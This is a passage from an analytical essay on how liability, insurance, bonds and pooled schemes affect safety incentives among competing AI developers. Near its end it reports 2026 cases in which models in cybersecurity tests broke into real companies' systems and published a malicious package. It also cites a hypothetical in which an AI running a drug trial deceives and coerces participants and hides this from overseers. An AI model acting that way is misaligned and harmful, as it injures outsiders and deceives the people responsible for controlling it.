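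Liability can also change which companies do the dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied risks such as exposure to substances that make workers ill many years later. A large company that expects lawsuits can hand the dangerous part of production to a small separate firm with few assets, which may have closed by the time its workers fall ill. Ringleb and Wiggins examined a wide range of hazardous industries during a period of growing liability, with important changes in the law in the early 1970s. They found that greater liability was associated with more small firms entering the hazardous sectors, and attributed this to companies trying to protect their assets from lawsuits.

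The number of small firms could also grow without any company using bankruptcy to avoid damages. When liability raises existing companies' costs, prices rise, and a newcomer that can pay its damages in full may find the market worth entering. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need to know whether the new firms had unusually few assets for the risks they took, or whether large companies had handed work to them.

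Later evidence on pollution is also less clear about the number of small firms. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares accidental releases across American states that introduced strict liability for polluters at different times. Strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of releases, after allowing for the possibility that states adopted it because they had many accidents. The effect varied with firm size. Small firms, which were partly sheltered from liability, may have specialised in riskier processes, but there weren't necessarily more of them.

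AI developers could divide their work in a similar way. A large developer might license its model to a small company that uses it to control power stations or prescribe drugs, and the small company would have little to lose if something went wrong. Ringleb and Wiggins's explanation relies partly on a long delay between exposure and illness, which gives firms time to disappear. Many AI accidents would probably cause harm sooner, but a developer could still set up the arrangement before releasing the product. Whether the developer escaped liability would depend on whether victims could also sue it.

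## Whether insurance, bonds or pooled liability can even out the exposure

A developer that can't pay for the harm it causes has less reason to be careful than a richer rival under the same law. Several proposals would have insurers, investors or competing developers help pay the damages. Victims would then be more likely to get paid, but the poorer developer would gain a reason to delay a release only if the delay saved it money.

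### How a premium can reward care

Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident for which it would owe $1 billion. An insurer covering this risk expects to pay out $10 million a year on average, so it charges that much plus its own costs and profit. The developer then pays this premium every year instead of risking a $1 billion bill that would probably never come.

Suppose better monitoring of the developer's AI agents would cost $3 million a year and halve the risk. If the insurer lowers the premium to reflect this, the developer saves about $5 million a year and the monitoring pays for itself. If the insurer sets the premium by revenue alone, the developer saves nothing, because the insurer would have paid the damages anyway. Economists call this weaker incentive to prevent harm "moral hazard". A deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays, restores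 some of the incentive, but in this example even a $200 million deductible makes the monitoring worth only $1 million a year to the developer.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, suggests setting premiums by a model's training compute, its results on capability and safety evaluations, and how widely the developer deploys it. Training compute doesn't change when a developer delays releasing a finished model for a month to make it safer, so a premium that rewarded the delay would have to depend heavily on the evaluations or on the insurer's own inspections.

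Insurers may not be able to match each developer's premium to its risk. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a policy memo, warns that insurers tend to fall back on revenue and simple checklists when products change quickly and there is little data on past losses. Two developers could then pay the same premium even though only one tests its models rigorously. If the careful one had a 0.5 percent annual chance of the $1 billion accident and the other 1.5 percent, and both paid $10 million a year, the careful developer would subsidise its rival by $5 million a year. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff, whom the Institute for Law & AI quotes in a reply to them, also doubt that insurers will price AI cover in a way that encourages safety.

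Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance is unlikely to make companies bear the costs of their risks if the law doesn't hold them liable. An insurer has no reason to charge for harm that its client would never have to pay for.

The same accident risk can cost developers different amounts. A developer that buys insurance pays for the expected damages plus the insurer's margin. A rich developer can bear the risk itself and save the margin. A developer that insurers refuse can operate uninsured if the law allows it, risking only its own assets, but it may lose customers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that general liability and cyber policies are practically a prerequisite for selling to large businesses.

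### The market for AI cover in 2026

Insurers were becoming less willing to cover AI in the second half of 2026. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that they appeared to be preparing to exclude it. By November, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading through general liability policies, which cover injury and property damage, and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. Many other policies don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) cautions that this could lead to disputed claims. Courts usually read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour, so silence isn't always bad for the developer.

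Most of this reporting is about businesses that use AI, but a frontier developer needs the same kinds of policy. Some insurers do offer AI-specific cover. Weil notes that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and that underwriters at Lloyd's of London now back policies against chatbot errors.

Catastrophes are much harder to insure. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, is almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for any single error. If a company has a limit of $5 million per claim and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

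Insurers also worry about many claims arriving at once. Thousands of businesses may build on the same version of one model, so a single faulty update could cause losses for all of them. The memo on mandatory insurance compares this to the CrowdStrike security update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows devices in 2024. One firm estimated that insured losses could reach $1.5 billion.

Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of liability cover. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and a few companies hold several such policies. All US property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital, according to figures he cites from American insurance regulators. A $500 billion AI accident would use up nearly half of that money, which also has to cover hurricanes and car crashes.

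Frontier developers appear to have far less cover than that ceiling, since OpenAI's is reportedly $300 million at most. In its stock market filing, Anthropic warns that insurers may lack both the expertise and the capacity to cover a catastrophe, EconoTimes reports. Even $20 billion is no longer a large sum for these companies. Trout counted Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, among the smaller start-ups, but it now has more than $120 billion in cash.

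### Compulsory insurance that grows with capability

In 2024, Weil proposed that developers be required to carry more liability insurance as their models become more dangerous. A developer would not be allowed to deploy a model unless it could find an affordable policy or persuade its investors to provide enough capital to cover the risk. He repeated the proposal in a February 2026 talk, listed in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

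Weil thinks insurance has to be compulsory because a developer has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay, since the extra cover would protect only its victims. Under his plan, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, and the insurers would judge how dangerous each system was. They would reassess a developer after a major change, such as training a new frontier model or releasing a model's weights for anyone to download. A developer whose system was hard to evaluate would pay more for cover, which Weil likens to a tax on opacity.

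In the two-developer model, the effect of insurance depends heavily on its price. As before, A starts six months ahead and can pay for a $500 billion accident, while B has only $250 billion to lose. Suppose the law requires B to insure the $250 billion it can't pay, while A carries its own risk.

| B's cover | What the insurer charges | Who is ahead after both have waited |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | B, by 0.9 months |
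| $250 billion | A flat fee, however safe B's system is | B, by 0.9 months |
| $250 billion | The expected loss | A, by 6 months |
| $250 billion | Twice the expected loss | A, by 10 months |
| $250 billion | Five times the expected loss | A, by 17 months |
| $20 billion | The expected loss | B, by 0.2 months |

A premium equal to the expected loss makes B exactly as careful as A and restores A's six-month lead. A flat fee gives B no more reason to wait than it had without insurance. If the insurer charges a multiple of the expected loss, every reduction in risk saves B more than it would save A, so B waits longer and falls further behind.

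Insurance could quite plausibly cost several times the expected loss. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) estimates that investors would want five to seven times the expected loss to cover an AI catastrophe, because nobody knows how likely one is. If B pays five times the expected loss, its chance of winning in the model is 22 percent, compared with 52 percent if it goes uninsured. Compulsory insurance could therefore turn the poorer developer's advantage into a serious disadvantage.

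Weil's plan would increase that handicap by letting rich developers carry their own risk. Trout would bar developers from insuring themselves through a pure captive, an insurer that covers only the firm that owns it. If A also had to buy $250 billion of outside cover, priced at five times the expected loss, both developers would wait 21 months and A would keep its six-month lead. Trout prefers a single specialised insurer for a few major developers, ideally one they own together.

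But no insurer can sell B anything like $250 billion of cover. A $20 billion requirement would even out what developers could lose in accidents of up to that size. This would mainly affect start-ups, because the leading companies can already pay that much. Trout likewise expects insurance to fix the problem of unpayable judgments for smaller frontier firms but to make little difference for the largest ones.

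Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, since a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer too. He argues that the precautions insurers would reward, such as protecting models against theft and containing them during tests, also make the worst catastrophes less likely. He seems right about disasters that start with the same failures as ordinary accidents. But rewarding these precautions wouldn't correct the inequality between A and B, because B would still have less to lose in a catastrophe.

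An insurer's refusal could also change the ranking directly. If an insurer turns down the second-placed developer because its system is unsafe, the developer drops out of the race, as Weil intends. He describes a company that has to slow down because it can't afford the premium as "the system working". But if the insurer refuses because it doesn't understand an unusual safety method, the developer loses its place for no good reason.

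### Collateral and catastrophe bonds

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan proposes that an independent custodian or a separate legal entity hold the money developers set aside before deploying a system, until the system proves safe. This would prevent a developer from escaping liability by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with few assets, and would keep other creditors from taking the money first.

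However, collateral can't give a poorer developer more to lose than it can raise. If the law requires $250 billion from each developer, B can barely provide it, and A still has another $250 billion at stake in a larger accident. If the law requires $500 billion, B can't deploy.

A deposit that every developer can raise still costs some more than others. A $50 billion deposit would tie up 38 percent of Anthropic's cash. It would cost $2.5 billion a year for a developer that pays 5 percent a year for capital, and $6 billion for one that pays 12 percent. The deposit makes each developer's loss more certain, but it favours those that can raise money cheaply.

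Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds instead, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors' money goes into a separate entity, and the developer pays them interest. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, the entity pays out the money and the investors lose it. The developer's reason to be careful comes from the interest rate, which would rise or fall with an independent index of its safety practices. (Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he has an interest in this kind of market.)

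Reti and Weil estimate an interest rate of 10 to 14 percent for a bond with an expected loss of 2 percent a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide a total of $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which is still at most 1 percent of the harm in the two-developer example. The cost would also be small for the developers, so bonds of this size would be unlikely to change their ranking.

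The event that triggers the payout also matters. If the trigger is a court award against the developer, the payout depends on that developer's own conduct but may take years. A payout based on losses across the AI industry avoids arguments over who caused what, but Reti and Weil acknowledge it could weaken each developer's reason to be careful. They hope different interest rates would make up for this.

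### The nuclear industry's pool

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made American nuclear operators share the cost of a large accident. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceed that, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute the same amount per reactor, up to about $166 million, whether or not they caused the accident. With about 95 reactors, this provides roughly $16 billion, and the Act limits the industry's liability to that total.

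In his 2024 article, Weil objects to using the Price-Anderson Act as a model for AI because the public bears any losses above its liability limit. He thinks this may be acceptable for nuclear power, where regulators know how to make plants safe and can order operators to do it. Nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst accidents. He thinks the Act makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes. By 2026 he was citing its pooled contributions with approval, so his objection seems to be to the limit.

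Even without a limit, equal contributions remove much of the reason to be careful. Suppose five evenly matched developers compete for a $100 billion prize, with the same 10 percent starting risk and *β* and *κ* as in the two-developer model. If one causes a $500 billion accident, each pays $100 billion. They all have the same exposure, but a developer that makes its own system safer reduces its expected bill by only a fifth of the harm it prevents. In this race, a developer waits only if causing an accident would cost it more than about $120 billion, so none waits. If the developer that caused the accident had to pay the full $500 billion, each would wait about 14 months.

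The ranking stays the same in both cases. Safety depends on how much of its expected loss a developer can avoid by being careful, and a pool can make that amount very small while keeping everyone's exposure equal.

### Shared residual liability

Friedman's proposal, shared residual liability, avoids part of this problem. A developer that causes a catastrophe pays until it has nothing left, and all the other frontier developers then share the remaining cost. The proposal is modeled on the state guaranty funds in American insurance, through which insurers cover claims against a bankrupt member.

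Each developer's share would depend on how risky the developer is. Friedman suggests a formula based on computing power, the number of model parameters (the values adjusted during training) and AI revenue. The formula would resemble the one that determines banks' charges for federal deposit insurance.

Friedman's main hope in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* is that developers would start watching one another. The paper argues that a company that might have to pay for a competitor's catastrophe has a stake in preventing it. Developers could agree on safety practices and outside audits, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary. They might also share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI systems, which they currently have little reason to give away. They could insure one another through a jointly owned company, as many large American law firms do, with better cover for members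 that meet higher safety standards.

Friedman also addresses the worry that developers will take more risks because others would pay. He argues that if a developer that causes harm must lose everything before the others contribute, it has no more reason to be reckless than it has now. But he isn't certain that bankrupting it is always wise, since it might be close to an important safety discovery, or a less careful competitor might buy its assets. He therefore considers letting the others contribute earlier, perhaps through loans that the developer would have to repay.

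In the two-developer model, the scheme doesn't make B any more careful. If B causes the $500 billion accident, it loses its $250 billion and A pays the other $250 billion. B stood to lose $250 billion before the scheme, so it still waits 2.9 months. A's own delay doesn't make B's system any safer, so A still waits 9.8 months. B still releases first, by about a month. Victims are better off, but A, the more careful developer, now expects to pay $18.7 billion towards B's accidents.

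It would be worse if the rival had to contribute earlier and was not repaid. If each developer paid only the first $100 billion for its own accidents and its rival paid the rest, neither would wait at all.

Risk-based shares help only if the formula measures how careful a developer is. A formula based on computing power and revenue mainly charges developers for being large, because neither falls when a developer spends longer on testing. The leader would therefore often owe the most. A share that fell as a developer proved its system safer would reward care, but only by reducing what that developer owes for other companies' catastrophes. To give B the same reason to wait as A has, the scheme would in effect have to treat A as B's insurer and charge B in advance for the $250 billion that A might have to pay, at a rate that fell as B's system became safer.

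Any further safety benefit has to come from monitoring. Suppose A has a tool that would halve the risk from B's system. Without shared liability, A would lose by giving it to B, because B would no longer need to wait and A's chance of winning would fall from 48 to 42.5 percent, costing A $5.8 billion in expected prize money. With shared liability, A also saves $6.2 billion, because B's chance of causing an accident falls from 7.5 to 5 percent. Sharing the tool becomes slightly worthwhile for A, which supports Friedman's argument, but B releases about three months earlier and gains further on A.

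A could also demand that B slow down. That would improve A's chance of winning as well as lower its expected bill, so B would have good reason to doubt that the demand was really about safety. B may also refuse to show an unreleased model to a competitor. Friedman's comparison with law firms is encouraging, but a law firm can seldom gain a dominant position by delaying another's work. An independent auditor or a jointly owned insurer would probably get access more easily than A.

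### The government as insurer

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover catastrophes too large for private insurers. Developers would have to join the programme and pay fees based on their risk. The government would estimate this risk by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, using a scoring method designed to reward honest and careful answers.

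This could in principle cover the whole $250 billion that B can't pay. Unlike private investors, the government wouldn't need to charge several times the expected loss. If the fees were accurate and fell when a developer made its system safer, B would wait as long as A and the original order would return. Trout has since described such fees as effectively a tax on risk and suggested spending the money on safety. The tax can work even for a catastrophe that would leave nobody to compensate, since developers pay it beforehand.

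The fee is hard to set because the risk is hard to estimate. If experts disagree about whether a system has a 1 or a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the fee could be wrong by a factor of ten. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, also questions whether governments should back a private technology with public money when, unlike vaccines, it doesn't clearly provide a public good. Fees that were too low would subsidize developers, and the riskiest developer would benefit most.

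### What happened to fuel tanks and oil wells

Experience with leaking fuel tanks suggests that how insurers set prices can change behaviour considerably. American petrol stations have to show that they can pay to clean up leaks from their underground tanks. In many states a public fund covers the cost, and station owners pay about the same whether their tanks are new or about to fail. Michigan closed its fund to new claims in the 1990s, so owners there had to buy private insurance, which cost more for tanks that were likely to leak.

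*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared Michigan, which switched from a public fund to private insurance, with a state that kept its fund. The switch reduced tank leaks by more than 20 percent, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years, as owners closed or replaced risky tanks before they failed. This is good evidence for premiums that track risk, but insurers can easily check a tank's age and construction. They have nothing as reliable for judging whether a new AI model will deceive its users.

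The other important study is about which companies stay in business. Texas used to let many oil and gas producers pay a small yearly fee instead of guaranteeing they could pay to clean up their wells. In the early 2000s the state began to require a bond from all of them, typically $25,000 to $250,000 depending on how many wells they had. A bond company promised to pay if the producer didn't, and could charge a risky producer more or turn it away.

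Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that the rule pushed about 6 percent of producers out of the market almost immediately. The producers that left were mostly small and more likely than others to have poor environmental records, and larger companies took over many of their wells. The smallest 80 percent of the remaining producers cut their oil output by about 4 percent on average, while the largest 20 percent, which produced most of the oil, kept producing as before. Environmental outcomes, including groundwater pollution, improved sharply.

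Texas's bond requirement made producers safer partly by changing who was in the market. Small producers had been able to drill cheaply because they could go bankrupt instead of cleaning up, and the rule removed that advantage. Critics of equal liability are right that such a rule moves business towards larger firms, but in Texas, at least part of that shift came from removing an unfair advantage.

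An AI insurance requirement could do the same to start-ups that rely on having few assets to lose. The leading developers could all afford $20 billion of cover, so a requirement of that size probably wouldn't change their order. It would be harder on a newcomer trying to catch up with a few billion dollars, even if its system was as safe as theirs. Weil's version would at least spare small companies with harmless models, because the required cover grows with what a model can do.

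## Whether liability works like a minimum standard when systems differ in risk

Equal liability would slow some developers more than others if their systems differed in risk, even if every developer could pay any judgment in full. In the earlier model, developers A and B each started with a 10 percent chance of causing a major accident. Suppose A's system starts at 20 percent instead.

A lawmaker who wanted to treat A and B alike could require the same amount of care from both, such as a year of testing, or cap the risk that a system may pose at release. In the model, liability works much more like a cap than a required delay, though it imposes neither.

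### The delays differ but the final risk does not

As before, A is six months ahead, the prize is $100 billion, an accident costs the developer responsible $500 billion, and each month of safety work removes about a tenth of the remaining risk. Only the starting risk *h* differs, so subtracting B's delay from A's leaves

*s*_A − *s*_B = (1/*β*) · ln(*h*_A/*h*_B)

If A's system is twice as dangerous as B's, A waits almost 17 months and B almost 10, a difference of 6.9 months. A goes from six months ahead to about one month behind, and its chance of winning falls from 61 to 48 percent. With a six-month lead, A would stay ahead only if its system were less than 1.8 times as dangerous as B's.

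Yet both systems end up equally safe. Putting each developer's delay back into the expression for the remaining risk, *h* · exp(−*βs*), gives

final risk = *Πκp*(1 − *p*) / (*βL*)

The starting risk doesn't affect the risk level at which a developer stops delaying, because the value of another month's delay depends on how dangerous the system is now. Here both developers stop at 3.75 percent.

The table compares this result with a cap at the same level and with a fixed delay. All three rules make the two developers wait about 27 months in total.

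| Rule | Extra time A waits | A's final risk | B's final risk | Who releases first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must wait 13.3 months | None | 5.3% | 2.6% | A, by 6 months |
| No system may exceed 3.75% | 6.9 months | 3.75% | 3.75% | B, by 0.9 months |
| Both are liable for $500 billion | 6.9 months | 3.75% | 3.75% | B, by 0.9 months |

The fixed delay preserves the order, but the two risks add up to 7.9 percent, compared with 7.5 percent under liability. The safer developer waits 3.5 months longer than under liability and the more dangerous one 3.5 months less, although a month of work on A's system removes more risk.

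If A's accident would be twice as costly as B's instead of twice as likely, and A could pay for it, A would again wait 6.9 months longer and finish with half B's chance of an accident. So liability evens out expected damages rather than the chance of an accident.

### When the final risks differ anyway

The final risk depends on the prize *Π*, the sum *L* that a developer can lose, and the usefulness *β* of extra time. If any of these differs between A and B, their final risks can differ. In each row below, A's system still starts out twice as dangerous as B's.

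| What else differs | Extra time A waits | A's final risk | B's final risk | Who releases first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.9 months | 3.75% | 3.75% | B, by 0.9 months |
| A's prize is $200 billion | None | 7.1% | 3.6% | A, by 6 months |
| A can lose only $250 billion | None | 7.1% | 3.6% | A, by 6 months |
| *β* is half as large for A | 10 months | 7.3% | 3.7% | B, by 4 months |

A might gain more than B from the new model because it could also use it in a search engine it already owns. That gives A more reason to hurry, which exactly offsets the larger damages it can expect, so it waits no longer than B. Having fewer assets has the same effect. In both cases A keeps its lead only because liability has failed to slow the more dangerous developer enough, so an unchanged ranking doesn't always mean the rule is working.

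When the developers differ in *β*, A's safety work is less productive than B's, so A waits 10 months longer and still releases a system that is twice as risky.

### Whether A's lost lead is a defect

Someone who supports equal liability because it is supposed to be neutral should count A's lost lead as a defect, since the law applied to everyone and still put A behind. A leader that foresaw this would also have good reason to lobby against the law, even if its supporters promised that it wouldn't change who leads.

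Weil, by contrast, considers it an advantage that liability is "naturally calibrated to the scale and likelihood of the risks". By that reasoning, part of A's lead came from imposing risk on other people, and the law has stopped A from gaining that way.

Weil's view is more convincing if developers can choose how dangerous their systems are. If A found a design with half the starting risk, liability would let it release more than six months earlier and keep its lead. A fixed delay would not reward A for finding that design, because A would have to wait 13.3 months with either one. If A could reduce the extra danger only by waiting, the loss of its lead would be harder to justify as an incentive, though the wait would still make its system safer.

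### When a standard does better than liability

A risk cap would hold A to 3.75 percent no matter how large its prize or how few its assets. But a regulator would have to measure each system's risk before release, and no reliable method exists for frontier models. A tax on risk would require the same measurement. Shavell (2011) points out in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* that liability doesn't require the state to estimate expected harm, because injurers pay for the harm that occurs.

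Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that determine whether liability or regulation is better:

- whether firms or the authorities know more about the risk
- whether firms can pay for the harm
- whether victims might not sue
- what each system costs to run

Liability works better than regulation when firms know more than regulators do, and it is often cheaper because courts act only after an accident. But regulation works better when firms can't pay damages or are unlikely to be sued.

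*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives a numerical example in which an accident at a firm would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Each firm knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the distribution across firms, so it has to set one standard for all of them. The best standard requires every firm to spend $86.12 on care, which is the right amount for a firm that would do the average harm of $55,000. Firms that would do less harm than that spend too much on care, and those that would do more spend too little.

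Whether liability improves on this depends on how much of the harm a firm expects to pay for.

| Firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better on its own | Best standard if firms are also liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Standard | $86.12 |

In the top two rows, the best policy is to combine liability with a lower standard. A $70 standard affects only firms that would do less than about $13,000 of harm, because liability already makes the others spend more. In the bottom row, liability is so weak that it adds nothing to the standard.

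The regulator may also know something that firms don't. In an extended version of the example, with the same assets and chance of a lawsuit as in the top row, the best standard rises to $81 if the regulator knows that a danger common to all firms is worse than the firms think. If the danger is smaller than they think, no standard is needed. An intelligence agency might know that terrorists were close to using AI to build a weapon, which would make every developer's model more dangerous than the developer believed.

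For frontier AI, liability is probably better for ordinary accidents, which large developers can pay for and understand better than an agency does. Standards are more useful against catastrophes that no developer could pay for. A modest standard would also help when developers have unequal assets. In the earlier example, where the systems were equally risky but B had only half as much to lose as A, B waited 2.9 months and overtook A. If the law also required everyone to wait at least nine months, A would finish 4.9 months ahead.

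A standard that requires only effort may improve safety less than it seems to. In Gan's model, developers that had to put more computing power into safety responded by racing faster.

### Reasonable care as a common floor

Negligence is the part of liability law closest to a common minimum standard. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that courts expect the same care from everyone in a similar position. They judge a newly licensed teenager and a professional racing driver by the same standard, and would expect a hobbyist who builds AI models to know the same common techniques as a paid expert.

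If courts regarded 10.3 months of safety work as reasonable for both A and B, both would comply and A would keep its six-month lead. But A's system would have a 7.1 percent chance of causing an accident and B's 3.6 percent, and neither developer would owe anything if its system caused one. Courts could instead decide what is reasonable based on each system's risk. Choi notes that the standard can vary with the type of model and its use. If a court required enough extra time from A, A would lose its lead, just as it does under strict liability.

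Competition can also push the standard too low. In the earlier example, a $3 million round of tests prevents $6 million of expected harm. If every frontier developer skips the tests to save two months, a court that equates reasonable care with common practice will excuse them all, leaving their competitive positions unchanged and outsiders to bear the harm.

Choi says that following industry practice isn't enough if the whole industry takes too little care. But he doesn't think courts would expect a developer to use cutting-edge research, so a victim might struggle to show that a precaution no developer uses was necessary. This would be even harder under the standard for doctors and lawyers, who are liable only if they depart from an established practice in their profession. Choi thinks this standard may suit AI better because practices are changing quickly. But the standard would give developers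 racing one another considerable influence over the rule used to judge them.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with some reservations, because it covers many of the ways a model can do harm. Product liability generally applies to things a company sells or distributes, so it may not cover a model that causes harm while its developer is using it internally, a stolen model, or many models that developers release for free.

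Ramakrishnan also argues that a negligence rule can account for benefits to outsiders. Suppose a model helps both criminals and the people who repair software find flaws. Strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm the criminals cause but doesn't credit it for the repairs, so the developer may withhold a tool that does more good than harm.

He admits that negligence law has gaps. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, for instance, the customer may have no claim, because existing negligence law rarely covers purely financial losses. He wants courts to extend the developer's duty of care to such cases. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from the fact that a model clearly malfunctioned, so the victim wouldn't have to find out what the developer did wrong. This would move negligence some way towards strict liability.

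Weil had already made the opposing case in 2024, in reply to an article Ramakrishnan co-wrote. He mainly objects that negligence gives developers little reason to look for new precautions, because it rewards only established ones. He proposes paying for benefits to outsiders directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of excusing developers from the cost of accidents.

Weil's argument depends on developers being able to find new precautions at a reasonable cost. Choi points out that if they can't, strict liability is only a penalty. Suppose A and B both start at 10 percent risk, but a month of work removes only 2 percent of the remaining risk instead of 10 percent. Neither would gain by waiting. B would expect to lose $11 billion by releasing at once, so it would do better to stay out of the market. Choi acknowledges that people who think AI isn't ready for release may want this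 effect. But it would keep out the developer that was behind, even though its system was no more dangerous than the leader's.

### Where differences in risk come from

A developer with more users can expect more accidents. Under the formula, a developer with ten times its rival's expected damages would wait 23 months longer. But more users also bring more revenue, and if the prize were ten times as large too, the developer would wait no longer than its rival. A developer therefore need not lose its lead just because it has more users.

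Autonomy is different because it can raise the risk per user. When a chatbot suggests a bad command, the user has a chance to notice the mistake, but an agent may run the command itself. If customers don't pay much more for the agent, its developer has to wait longer to release it under equal liability.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so anyone can run and modify the models. They can't take the weights back if they discover a danger later. They may also avoid paying for some of the harm their models cause. Choi thinks a developer has a stronger argument that harm was unforeseeable if someone else has retrained the model and its behaviour has changed substantially.

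Weil believes Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open models to build a biological weapon. Meta would not be liable if Chinese developers learned from the model, OpenAI rushed in response, and OpenAI's system then caused an accident. An open developer could therefore create more risk than a closed one but pay for a smaller share of it.

Security matters because a thief can misuse a model that its developer has never released. Liability gives developers a reason to protect their models, but Weil doubts that they can keep out a hostile government's hackers and thinks they may need their own government's help.

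Developers also use powerful AI systems internally before releasing them. In the model, waiting longer makes the released system safer, but in practice it can also mean more months in which the system could do harm inside the company or during tests.

### The break-ins during tests in 2026

In 2026, models from several developers broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated target and find hidden information. The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google all involved the same outside testing firm, Irregular, and test environments that had internet access by mistake.

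Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic later found a fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

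Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, exploited a security flaw to get into another organisation's systems, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. Google confirmed that Gemini models had broken into three companies' systems in May, reportedly without retrieving any information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

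Meta had one case, Google three and Anthropic four, but these totals don't reliably show whose models are safest, because they depend on how many tests each company ran and how thoroughly it searched the records. Anthropic found its first three cases in 141,006 test runs, or one in 47,000, and later scanned about 481 million transcripts. A company that tested or searched less would probably find fewer cases even if its models behaved worse. Anthropic's models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of its released products, so its cases are weak evidence of the risk to the public.

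Differences between models from the same company are better documented. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. If their chances of causing a real accident differed by the same ratio, Mythos 5 would have to wait almost ten months longer under the formula. A developer could therefore lose its lead with one model and regain it with the next.

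The cases also show how a whole industry can take too little care. OpenAI has also reported an incident in one of Irregular's tests, so at least four frontier developers relied on this firm. Apparently none of them made sure its tests were cut off from the internet. Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. A court that took the four developers' practice as its standard might find that none of them was negligent. Under strict liability, each could have to pay for any harm its own model caused, although it might recover some of the money from Irregular.

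The companies differed in how they informed the public. Anthropic published its first three cases within a week of finding them. Google learned of its cases at the end of July but thought they didn't require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them in September, after a newspaper reported them.

Disclosure affects liability because victims can't sue over a break-in they don't know about. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. A developer can also inform the victims without telling the public. In the model, a developer that is sued after only half of its accidents waits 6.9 months less than an equally risky rival that is sued after every accident, which is enough to overtake a rival six months ahead.

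### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's plan to charge developers for catastrophes that didn't happen depends on smaller accidents that reveal the danger.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human overseers. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion on average. That is an expected cost of $2 billion, so the developer pays $2 billion in punitive damages on top of the $10 million. The punitive damages come to $20 million per participant.

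The punitive damages are 200 times the compensation, far more than courts usually allow, and a victim could rarely prove the malice or recklessness required to win them. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. He concedes that juries would struggle to quantify a catastrophe that didn't happen, but says regulators have to make the same estimate earlier and with less evidence.

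The $2 billion award covers the whole risk only if every system this dangerous leads to such a lawsuit. If only one in ten does, developers can expect to pay $200 million per system for a risk worth $2 billion. The award would have to be $20 billion to cover the full risk.

Equal awards could also penalize one developer more than another whose system is just as dangerous. Suppose A's and B's systems are equally likely to cause a catastrophe, but A's is twice as likely to cause a small accident first. If the punitive damages are the same for each near miss, A can expect to pay twice as much. If neither developer expected to pay any other damages, A would wait 6.9 months longer than B and lose its six-month lead. Yet B's system is arguably worse, because it gives less warning. Courts could award more against B when one of its rare near misses came to light, but they would have to estimate how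 rare such cases were.

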